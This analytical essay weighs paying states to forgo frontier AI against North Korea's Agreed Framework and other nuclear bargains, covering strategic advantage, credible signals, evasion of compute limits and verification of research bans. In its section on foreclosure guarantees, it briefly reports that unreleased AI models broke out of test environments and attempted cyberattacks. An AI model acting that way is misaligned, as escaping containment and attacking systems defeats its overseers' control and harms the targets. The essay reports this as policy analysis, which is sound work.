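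American suspicions about uranium enrichment predated the crisis of 2002. In March 2000 Clinton waived the requirement to certify to Congress that North Korea was not seeking to enrich uranium. Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's president, later wrote in his memoirs that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had supplied North Korea with nearly two dozen centrifuges. Those centrifuges could not have enriched enough uranium for a bomb, but North Korean engineers could have copied them.

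In November 2002 the CIA told Congress that North Korea was building a plant that could make enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. American confidence later fell, and in February 2007 an intelligence official told the Senate that the agencies had only "mid-level" confidence that the uranium programme still existed.

North Korea removed most doubt about its ability to enrich uranium in November 2010, when it showed Hecker a modern hall at Yongbyon with what his hosts said were 2,000 centrifuges. He estimated that such a plant, if rearranged, could make up to 40 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. That is at least as many as the small reactor's plutonium could supply. Foreign monitors had been in the building until April 2009, so North Korea had fitted out the hall in about a year and a half. It could hardly have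 done so without years of earlier work elsewhere.

The plant that Hecker saw does not prove that the CIA was right about its scale eight years earlier. The two sides also still disagree about what was said at the October 2002 meeting. The American delegation understood the North Koreans to have admitted a weapons programme, but North Korea later maintained that its officials had only claimed a right to such weapons. It is also unclear whether North Korea began enrichment as a hedge it had always intended, or because oil was arriving late and relations were not improving. Either way, the payments did not remove North Korea's reason to keep a weapons option, and the freeze left it a way to do so.

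### Why the motive may be stronger with AI

The freeze did not greatly change the military balance between North Korea and the United States. The United States already had thousands of nuclear warheads, so a few more would hardly have made North Korea less safe. But a state paid to forgo frontier AI could fall much further behind while it held back.

The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power so large that its holder could override all rivals with little loss to itself. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use such an advantage to threaten their survival. The paper aims to prevent a war that a frightened rival might start and does not discuss payments, but a state paid to hold back would have the same fear.

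It is far from clear that AI could give any state such an advantage. The state would have to reduce the damage it expected from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a level it could bear. Patell and Guest point out that governments may act on the fear anyway. They cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

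A decisive advantage would also undermine every other promise in the bargain. States normally keep agreements partly because they will need each other's cooperation again. A payer that no longer needed anyone's cooperation could stop paying, and the recipient could not retaliate. Patell and Guest think that a dominant United States would still lose something by breaking its word, since it might prefer leading by prosperity to ruling by force. But they doubt that this alone would reassure anyone.

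The effect on a payment can be put in a simple inequality. Let V be the loss to the recipient if a rival overpowers it, and r the amount by which holding back raises the chance of that happening. Let c be the cost of its own AI programme, which it saves by holding back, and b the payment. Restraint is worthwhile if

b + c > r × V.

The table sets V at 1,000 and c at 50, with illustrative values for r.

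| Situation | Rise in danger (r) | Expected loss (r × V) | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recipient could not have caught up anyway | 1% | 10 | None |
| Both sides stop, and inspectors catch most cheating | 4% | 40 | None |
| The payer continues but shares control | 15% | 150 | More than 100 |
| The payer continues alone | 40% | 400 | More than 350 |

A government that regards its survival as nearly priceless would put V far higher, and no realistic payment could then make up for a large r. Reducing the danger would be much cheaper than compensating for it. Holding back can also reduce the danger. If a government thinks racing could provoke an attack or produce an AI system that nobody controls, r may be close to zero or even negative, and the government may need no payment.

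China's official statements are consistent with Salib and Goldstein's claim that it will refuse permanent second place. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023 declares that all countries have an equal right to develop AI and opposes exclusive groups that obstruct others from doing so. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, the Chinese side protested American restrictions on its AI industry. Beijing evidently connects AI risk with those restrictions, though it did not call the talks themselves a form of containment. An American offer to pay China to forgo frontier AI would strengthen the connection.

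### Mutual limits and shared power

The most direct way to reduce the danger is for the payer to accept limits too. If each side stops where it stands, the leader keeps its lead. If both accept a common ceiling at the leader's present level, the follower can catch up before it has to stop. The follower would be much more likely to accept the ceiling, but a leader that treats its lead as a defence, as Washington does, would find it hard to agree to lose it.

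Payments could still have a role in such a deal. Stopping would cost some countries more than others, for example by leaving them with idle data centres, and payments could even out the burden. Money can compensate well for that economic loss, while the mutual limits would address the fear.

Power-sharing could reduce the danger to a follower without requiring the leader to stop. The follower could use the leader's best system for its own defence, or vote on how the leader used it. But a leader with a decisive advantage could ignore the vote, so the follower would want physical control over something the leader needed, such as part of the hardware, before that advantage appeared.

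### Signals and guarantees

If the leader will neither stop nor share power, it can try to show that it would not abuse its strength. Patell and Guest identify two obstacles. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that costs that restrain a state today may look trivial once AI has made it far richer and stronger. The second, the type shift problem, is that a government with peaceful intentions may change them, or lose office, before it gains the advantage.

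They compare four kinds of costly signal, meaning actions that are expensive enough to be believable.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A public promise | Only if it breaks its word | The gain from breaking it may be worth more than a good reputation |
| A sunk cost, such as an expensive gesture | Now, whatever it does later | An aggressive state would pay it too |
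| An instalment cost, such as upkeep | Later, whatever it does | An aggressive state would pay it too |
| A deposit that it can recover | Now, with a refund if it keeps its word | The deposit may become too small to matter |

In one model, a leader cannot prove that it is peaceful by spending money on a gesture. The leader loses c in a war, an aggressive leader gains D by using its advantage, and the gesture costs m. An aggressive leader would rather pay than face war unless m exceeds D + c. A peaceful leader gains nothing from the advantage, so it would prefer war to paying more than c. Any gesture expensive enough to deter an aggressive leader would therefore deter a peaceful one too. The same reasoning casts doubt on generous payments as a sign of good intentions, because a leader that planned to dominate its rivals would also pay them to stay behind.

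In the model, promises and deposits can work only if the leader would lose at least D by breaking its word. Patell and Guest suggest keeping American chips in a country that Washington does not control. American companies could use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. Such a deposit could last indefinitely. If it had a fixed refund date, an aggressive leader would know how long to wait. If the host were the state being paid for restraint, it could seize the chips and use them to restart its own programme. A neutral host with the power to destroy them would be safer for both sides.

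Foreclosure guarantees go further by making an attack difficult or impossible. Developers could build AI systems that lack dangerous capabilities, or that refuse to use them even if their own government asks. Weapons could be designed to work only in response to an attack, or to switch off when they enter a rival's airspace. Another scheme would automatically disable important American assets after a first strike. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a loosely similar rule, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

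These guarantees face serious technical problems. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and Salib and Goldstein mention several recent cases in which unreleased models broke out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. The rival would also have to confirm that no undisclosed system existed. A harmless research model might still invent something its owner could turn into a weapon, or help build a successor without the guarantee. Designing each model to pass on the guarantee would make later models harder to correct if something went wrong.

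Some weaker measures are available now. Patell and Guest propose writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how American models should behave, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike. Several of these could backfire. For instance, new rules for secret AI weapons might convince a rival that such weapons were close.

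They think the measures would probably not completely reassure a rival that is sure the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it, although a large policy effort combined with technical breakthroughs might make a promise believable. If the rival is uncertain on both points, which they consider more realistic, a modest increase in confidence could be enough to prevent a war.

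That second conclusion carries over less well to a payment for restraint, because reassurance strong enough to prevent a war could still be much too weak to keep a state from building AI. In their model, if a peaceful leader may turn aggressive, the rival will tolerate a chance p of this only if p is no greater than c/V, where c is now the rival's own cost of acting. If being overpowered would cost 1,000 (V) and a war would cost 500 (c), the rival will accept a chance of up to 50 per cent before it attacks. Continuing its own AI programme costs far less than a war. If that costs 50 and would remove the danger, the rival will accept a chance of no more than 5 per cent before it resumes. A payment of 50 would raise the limit to 10 per cent.

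### Ways around a limit on compute

A state that still felt unsafe could look for an AI counterpart to uranium enrichment. An agreement can most easily limit the compute used in a training run, since large data centres are hard to hide. But AI also improves through better algorithms and data, which a compute limit does not cover.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that pace, two years later, a training run at the limit could reach a level of performance that originally required eight times as much compute.

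This is why *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) also covers how governments could check compliance with a ban on certain research. Scher, who works at MIRI, guesses that criminalising this research would cut effort on it to 1–10 per cent of its earlier level. The table shows the effect if progress slowed in the same proportion.

| Research effort | Gain from better algorithms after 2 years | After 5 years |
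|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8 times | About 180 times |
| 10% of the earlier level | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 1% of the earlier level | 1.02 times | 1.05 times |

Progress would probably not slow so neatly. Some of the best researchers might break the law, and a government could give them full support. But Scher notes that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and that some of the most important advances bring their full benefit only at large scale. A compute limit would therefore slow research somewhat even without a ban.

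A state could also gain advanced AI abilities through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. This takes far less compute than developing the same abilities from scratch. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had improved six smaller models by training them on about 800,000 examples produced with the help of its R1 model. A recipient paid in model access could collect large numbers of the model's answers and train its own model on them, while keeping every run below the agreed size. The payer could limit the number of queries and watch for suspicious patterns, but that would also make the service less useful to an honest recipient. A ban on distillation would have to cover models from other suppliers too, including those whose weights anyone can download.

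The last route is a hidden project. Scher cites a study which found that developers needed fewer than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, to develop about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. That is roughly a hundredth of the computing power at which the American rules of November 2026 begin to restrict remote access for Chinese companies. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. A large secret training run would be easier to detect, but a state could develop its methods in secret and wait for the agreement to collapse before using them at full scale.

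### Checking a ban on research

Scher lists 28 ways to check or support a ban on research, ranked informally by their benefits and drawbacks. Nobody has tried them together. For finding secret projects, he puts most weight on whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. Probably tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to focus on. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A fund for AI restraint could offer similar rewards and asylum for the informant's family.

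International inspectors could also have the right to search suspected sites at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand such inspections anywhere in another member state, but none has ever done so. Governments may hesitate to accuse each other, so a standing inspectorate should be able to act without a complaint.

Known AI companies would be easier to watch. An automated reviewer could read their code and experiment records and report only suspected violations, which would protect most trade secrets. Inspectors could also examine large training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would stop a state from developing a better algorithm in secret and then using it in a declared data centre. Unexplained improvements in finished models would be another warning sign, though current tests are too unreliable to prove a violation.

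Verifying a ban would get harder if AI systems took over most of the research. A secret project now needs experts and chips, and any of the experts might talk. Once AI could do the work, a state would need only the chips and a capable enough model. For this reason, Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem, and he is unsure how easily countries could verify a ban. He also warns that governments could use the surveillance needed for verification to repress political opponents or suppress legitimate science.

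Even with imperfect checks, an AI agreement can deal with the second route more clearly than the 1994 Agreed Framework did. The Framework banned enrichment only indirectly and did not specify what would happen to the oil deliveries if North Korea broke that ban. An AI agreement could ban specified research, distillation and undeclared data centres in its own text, and state which part of the payment would stop if inspectors found any of them. The limit on large training runs, and the payment for it, could then stay in force while the parties dealt with the violation.

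## How far two North Korean cases can guide AI bargains

Both reactor bargains collapsed and North Korea built nuclear weapons, but these failures are limited evidence about inducements in general, because both cases come from one state and the second grew out of the first. North Korea joined the NPT in return for Soviet reactors, and the inspections that followed exposed the undeclared plutonium that led to the 1994 bargain. The same family ruled throughout, and the same small reactor at Yongbyon was at issue both times.

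The two cases are therefore closer to one long observation than to two separate ones. Even two unrelated failures would be weak evidence of how often such bargains fail, because if half of all such bargains failed, two picked at random would both fail one time in four.

A single case can still show what is possible. The eight-year freeze shows that payment can stop a weapons programme, though the enrichment work shows that a state being paid may look for another route. Parts of a failed bargain can also work. Peh and Park (2026), in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, argue that people wrongly treat North Korea as proof that the NPT failed. The treaty and the IAEA cannot punish violators. Their job was to expose violations so that governments could respond, and they exposed North Korea's.

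### Why quiet successes go missing

Scholars have little to study when a state gives up a weapons option easily. In *Nuclear Bargaining*, Reardon (2010) compares American efforts to stop the programmes of North Korea, South Korea and Libya. He notes that Washington and Seoul negotiated mostly in private, without public threats or sanctions, so scholars have written much less about South Korea. Research that concentrates on isolated adversaries such as North Korea and Iran therefore overrepresents the disputes that were hardest to resolve.

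An invented example shows how much this can distort the record. Suppose governments strike 20 bargains and 15 succeed. If every failure becomes famous but only one success in five does, scholars will study five failures and three successes, and the success rate will appear to be 38 per cent instead of 75 per cent.

The same record can also make payments look more effective than they were. If ten of the 15 states that stopped would have done so anyway, payment changed the outcome in only five of the ten cases where it could have. A payer that chose states likely to stop anyway would have a high success rate even if its payments changed little.

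The history of nuclear weapons suggests that restraint is common. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. Carl Robichaud writes in the magazine Asterisk that only nine have nuclear weapons today, although about two dozen others keep some ability to build them. He thinks this is mainly because most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against the bomb. Some received security guarantees or civil technology, but many were never offered a deal like the Agreed Framework.

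### Four other nuclear bargains

In the early 1970s, South Korea tried to buy a plant from France that could have separated plutonium. The United States threatened to cut back its nuclear and military ties with Seoul if the purchase went ahead, and offered continued protection and help with nuclear power if it did not. Seoul joined the NPT in 1975 and cancelled the purchase in January 1976. Reardon finds that both the pressure and the rewards changed South Korea's behaviour, but that it did not give up its nuclear ambitions until after President Park was assassinated in 1979. The most valuable reward was an alliance that South Korea already had and could not replace.

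Ukraine inherited about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union broke up, though Moscow kept control of the launch codes. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed with Russia and the United States to send the warheads to Russia for dismantling, in return for reactor fuel, American aid and security assurances. Ukraine was first to ship at least 200 warheads within ten months, while Russia supplied fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. The exchange of warheads for fuel and aid worked, and the last warheads left in 1996. But the security assurances failed. Russia promised in December 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders, then seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

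Libya gave up its nuclear programme in December 2003 after five years of bargaining with the United States and Britain. Reardon describes a series of exchanges that moved from smaller issues to larger ones. The first concerned where to try two Libyans accused of bombing an American airliner over Lockerbie, in Scotland. Libya later accepted responsibility and paid compensation, and the United Nations lifted its sanctions. The talks turned to the nuclear programme only after that, and in return for giving it up Libya received better relations with Washington and acceptance of its government. Bush administration officials said that the invasion of Iraq had frightened the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, but according to the Korea Economic Institute most observers credited a patient campaign of sanctions and incentives. Libya kept its side of the bargain, but Gaddafi was overthrown and killed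 in 2011 during an uprising that NATO supported from the air.

Iran agreed in 2015 to remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges, to enrich uranium only to a level suitable for power reactors and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. In return, six world powers and the European Union agreed to lift nuclear-related sanctions. The main relief came in January 2016, six months after the agreement, as soon as the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps. The agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. President Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

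All four recipients in these cases carried out restraints they had accepted, at least for a time, which is a better record than North Korea's alone suggests. According to the Arms Control Association's *Bombs, Carrots, and Sticks*, inducements and conciliatory gestures were also the more important influence in Kazakhstan, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil. But a government considering a similar bargain today would worry about what happened afterwards to Ukraine, Libya and Iran. Ukraine and Iran both suffered when a party to the deal broke or abandoned its promises.

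### What statistical studies find

Larger comparisons reduce the risk of generalising from famous cases. Rupal Mehta, a political scientist, assembled data on all known nuclear weapons activity between 1945 and 2007 for her dissertation, *Deproliferation Dynamics* (2014). Nearly three times as many states had stopped such activity as had kept their programmes. Political and military rewards were associated with a higher chance of stopping, while economic sanctions and military force may have lowered it. Mehta attributes the poor record of threats partly to a selection effect, in which governments mostly threaten the states that want a bomb most, and those states are the least likely to give way.

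Mehta's 2019 book gives pressure a larger role. According to *Delaying Doomsday*, a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, the book concludes that rewards work best when combined with sanctions, or the threat of them, and a possibility of war. The reviewer objects that Mehta records sanctions only as present or absent, so penalties on a few officials count the same as cutting off a whole industry. He also notes that fear of attack is one reason states want a bomb, which makes it hard to tell what effect threats have.

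In *The Right Tool for the Job*, Petrovics (2021) tried to separate the effects of ten policies on states with weapons programmes between 1945 and 2012. Petrovics recorded whether each state reduced or expanded its enrichment and reprocessing plants in the year after it faced a policy, whereas earlier researchers had mostly asked whether a state eventually got the bomb or gave up. The table shows how often states did each, as a share of country-years (one country in one year).

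| Policy | Reduction without it | Reduction with it | Expansion without it | Expansion with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil nuclear cooperation agreement | 5.1% | 12.2% | 14.1% | 15.5% |
| Limited defence agreement | 6.3% | 13.7% | 14.9% | 14.1% |
| Foreign aid | 9.2% | 5.9% | 15.7% | 12.7% |
| Sanctions over the nuclear programme | 9.1% | 6.3% | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Military dispute | 6.5% | 8.6% | 10.5% | 16.2% |

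Petrovics concludes that lasting cooperation works better than coercion and that one-off payments such as aid do not help. The explanation is that agreeing to cooperate for years signals friendly intentions and so weakens the motive for a bomb, while a one-off payment does not.

The evidence for this is weaker once the analysis controls for other policies and the time period. A nuclear cooperation agreement is then associated with an 80 per cent increase in the odds of a reduction. The apparent benefit of defence agreements and the apparent harm from aid are no longer statistically significant. Military disputes are associated with nearly triple the odds of a reduction, but also with nearly double the odds of an expansion. The figures therefore support the claim that cooperation is safer than force more strongly than the claim that it is more effective.

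At least 32 of the 77 reductions in the comparison must have taken place in the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear-armed (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), because Petrovics's list of countries shows only 45 in all other states. When one of these five closed an old plant, it may simply have had enough bomb material. A payer would learn little from that about how to persuade a state without nuclear weapons.

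A nuclear cooperation agreement is not necessarily a payment for restraint, because governments tend to sign such agreements with countries they trust, which may have had less reason to build a bomb in the first place. Measuring plants a year later ensures that the policy came first, but it does not rule out this explanation. It also misses slow effects, as Petrovics acknowledges, which is a serious limitation when the benefit is a reactor that takes a decade to build. Other changes happened at the same time, such as nuclear exporters tightening their rules in the mid-1970s, as a critic of Miller's work on sanctions points out in H-Diplo/ISSF, an academic review forum.

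Nooruddin, in a study of economic sanctions submitted in 2001, deals with such selection by modeling the decision to impose sanctions together with their success. He finds that unmeasured factors that make sanctions more likely also make them less likely to work. A similar model of payments would be valuable, but the direction of the bias is harder to guess. A payer might pay its friends, who would have stopped anyway, or pay only when a crisis has left it no better choice, as in 1994.

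In a narrower study, *Empirical trends in sanctions and positive inducements in nonproliferation* (2012), Celia Reynolds and Wilfred Wan compiled chronologies of the sanctions and inducements that governments and international organisations used between 1990 and 2009 on the period's four main targets, Libya, Iraq, North Korea and Iran. These chronologies cannot show how often inducements work, because the four countries became the main targets by being difficult, and Reynolds and Wan themselves stress how much the four differ from other cases.

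Together, these studies make it hard to argue that rewards generally backfire. They do not show how much a given reward would achieve, and none covers a technology that changes as fast as AI.

### How AI restraint differs from nuclear restraint

**Speed of change.** A bomb needs about as much plutonium today as it did in 1994, so a freeze on plutonium stays effective for decades, whereas a limit on the size of AI training runs becomes less effective as methods improve. Governments also had time to repair the nuclear rules. Robichaud reckons that building a strong inspection system took three decades and shocks such as India's test in 1974 and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. AI negotiators probably would not have that long. The speed of AI progress makes it harder to pay states for restraint, especially with benefits that take years to deliver.

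**Visibility.** Barnett and Scher (2025) write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that other countries can notice frontier training fairly easily because it currently takes many thousands of advanced chips, though they warn that this could change. It is much harder to tell what a data centre is doing than to know that it exists. Robichaud notes that nuclear inspectors know which activities lead to a bomb, whereas experts have not agreed on which AI activities are unsafe. Nuclear work also leaves physical traces, like those in the samples that exposed North Korea's undeclared plutonium, but a finished training run may leave only records that its owner can erase. Paying a state to leave a large data centre idle is therefore easier than paying it to shut a hidden centrifuge hall, but paying it to keep the data centre running within limits is harder.

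A country can have as much nuclear electricity as it wants without having nuclear weapons. The NPT relies on this separation when it offers civil technology in exchange for military restraint. The civil and military uses of frontier AI are harder to separate, because the same model may help design drugs, write software and plan cyberattacks. A country that stopped developing such models would give up commercial gains along with military ones, so it would want a larger payment. Chips would be a risky form of payment because they also have both civil and military uses.

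**Private firms.** Kim Jong Il could freeze North Korea's reactors by giving an order, because the state owned them. Companies do most frontier AI development, so a government that sold restraint would have to stop its own firms and probably compensate them. The firms might lobby against the deal or move their work abroad. The price of restraint would be easier to set than it was with North Korea, because accountants can estimate a company's lost profits, but nobody can put a figure on a ruler's fear of attack.

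Far fewer states can train a frontier model today than could build a nuclear bomb if they tried, so a payer would have fewer programmes to buy out and fewer governments to monitor. This advantage is limited because the two states that matter most have little need of money, and it would shrink if training became cheap.

The United States was not racing North Korea to build nuclear weapons, but it is racing China to build AI. This competition makes a payment for restraint between the two leading AI countries much harder to arrange, because Beijing would have good reason to suspect that the United States was using safety as an excuse to slow a competitor.

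Rivalry between Washington and Beijing need not prevent them from jointly paying other states to forgo frontier AI. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals in the 1960s, but they negotiated the NPT together because neither wanted more nuclear-armed states. Washington and Beijing might similarly share an interest in discouraging a third country's frontier programme. A joint offer would be easier to arrange than mutual restraint, although other countries would see it as two leaders protecting their position.

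### Where the analogy misleads and where it helps

The best reason to distrust the Korean analogy is that it draws attention to the wrong fixes. The record suggests that the United States should have delivered sooner, funded its promises reliably and specified what would count as a breach. Better deliveries might well have saved the Agreed Framework. But even if a payer did all three in a bargain with a state at the AI frontier, the recipient would still be giving up economic growth and its standing relative to the payer. North Korea faced no comparable loss when it shut down a 5 MW reactor that contributed almost nothing to its economy.

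The analogy can also make a government too pessimistic. Many countries have little interest in a frontier programme and no quarrel with the state likely to pay them. They are much more like the nuclear cases that ended quietly than like North Korea. A government that expected every recipient to cheat might refuse cheap and useful agreements with these countries.

The reason to study Korea is the form of the bargain, in which one side stopped at once and the other promised benefits that depended on future governments. Bargains over other technologies, including AI, could take the same form, and similar problems have arisen with very different recipients. Iran is one example, and CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, adds Iraq, which remained under crippling sanctions after it dismantled its weapons of mass destruction in the 1990s. In CNAS's view, the United States has been unable more broadly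 to provide meaningful relief to countries that give up nuclear programmes.

Iran and Iraq differed from North Korea in wealth, ideology and location, so North Korea cannot be the only source of the difficulty. Washington's reversals on AI chips are another reason to take the difficulty seriously. The North Korean cases are therefore a fairly good guide to how an AI bargain could break down, but a poor one to what the restraint would cost, because so much more of frontier AI's value lies in ordinary commercial use.

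### Which lessons depend on North Korea

The terms of the 1994 agreement would have caused problems even if the recipient had been a prosperous middle power friendly with Washington. That country would have stopped its reactor program first and waited years for its main reward, so every delay would have increased its losses and given it a reason to doubt the remaining promises. It would have depended on money that Congress had to approve each year. If its officials had begun related work that the text did not clearly cover, the two sides would have had to argue about whether that ended the deal. These problems come from any exchange in which one side performs now and the other later.

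The security problem would probably have been much smaller with a friendly middle power, which would not have expected the United States to attack it and might already have been under American protection. How far this lesson applies therefore depends on relations between the payer and the recipient. It applies fully to an American bargain with China and hardly at all to one with Canada.

Other problems in the Korean case would have disappeared. The new recipient would have had a working electricity grid and diplomatic relations with its suppliers, so it would have avoided some of the construction delays. Oil deliveries a few weeks late would have been only a nuisance, because the country could buy its own oil. It might also have had no disputed stock of plutonium from before the agreement.

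Washington would also have had better alternatives to paying if North Korea had depended on foreign suppliers, as a state that trains AI models on imported chips does. South Korea, for example, relied on American troops and foreign nuclear suppliers, and by Reardon's account it cancelled its French plant within about a year of coming under serious pressure.
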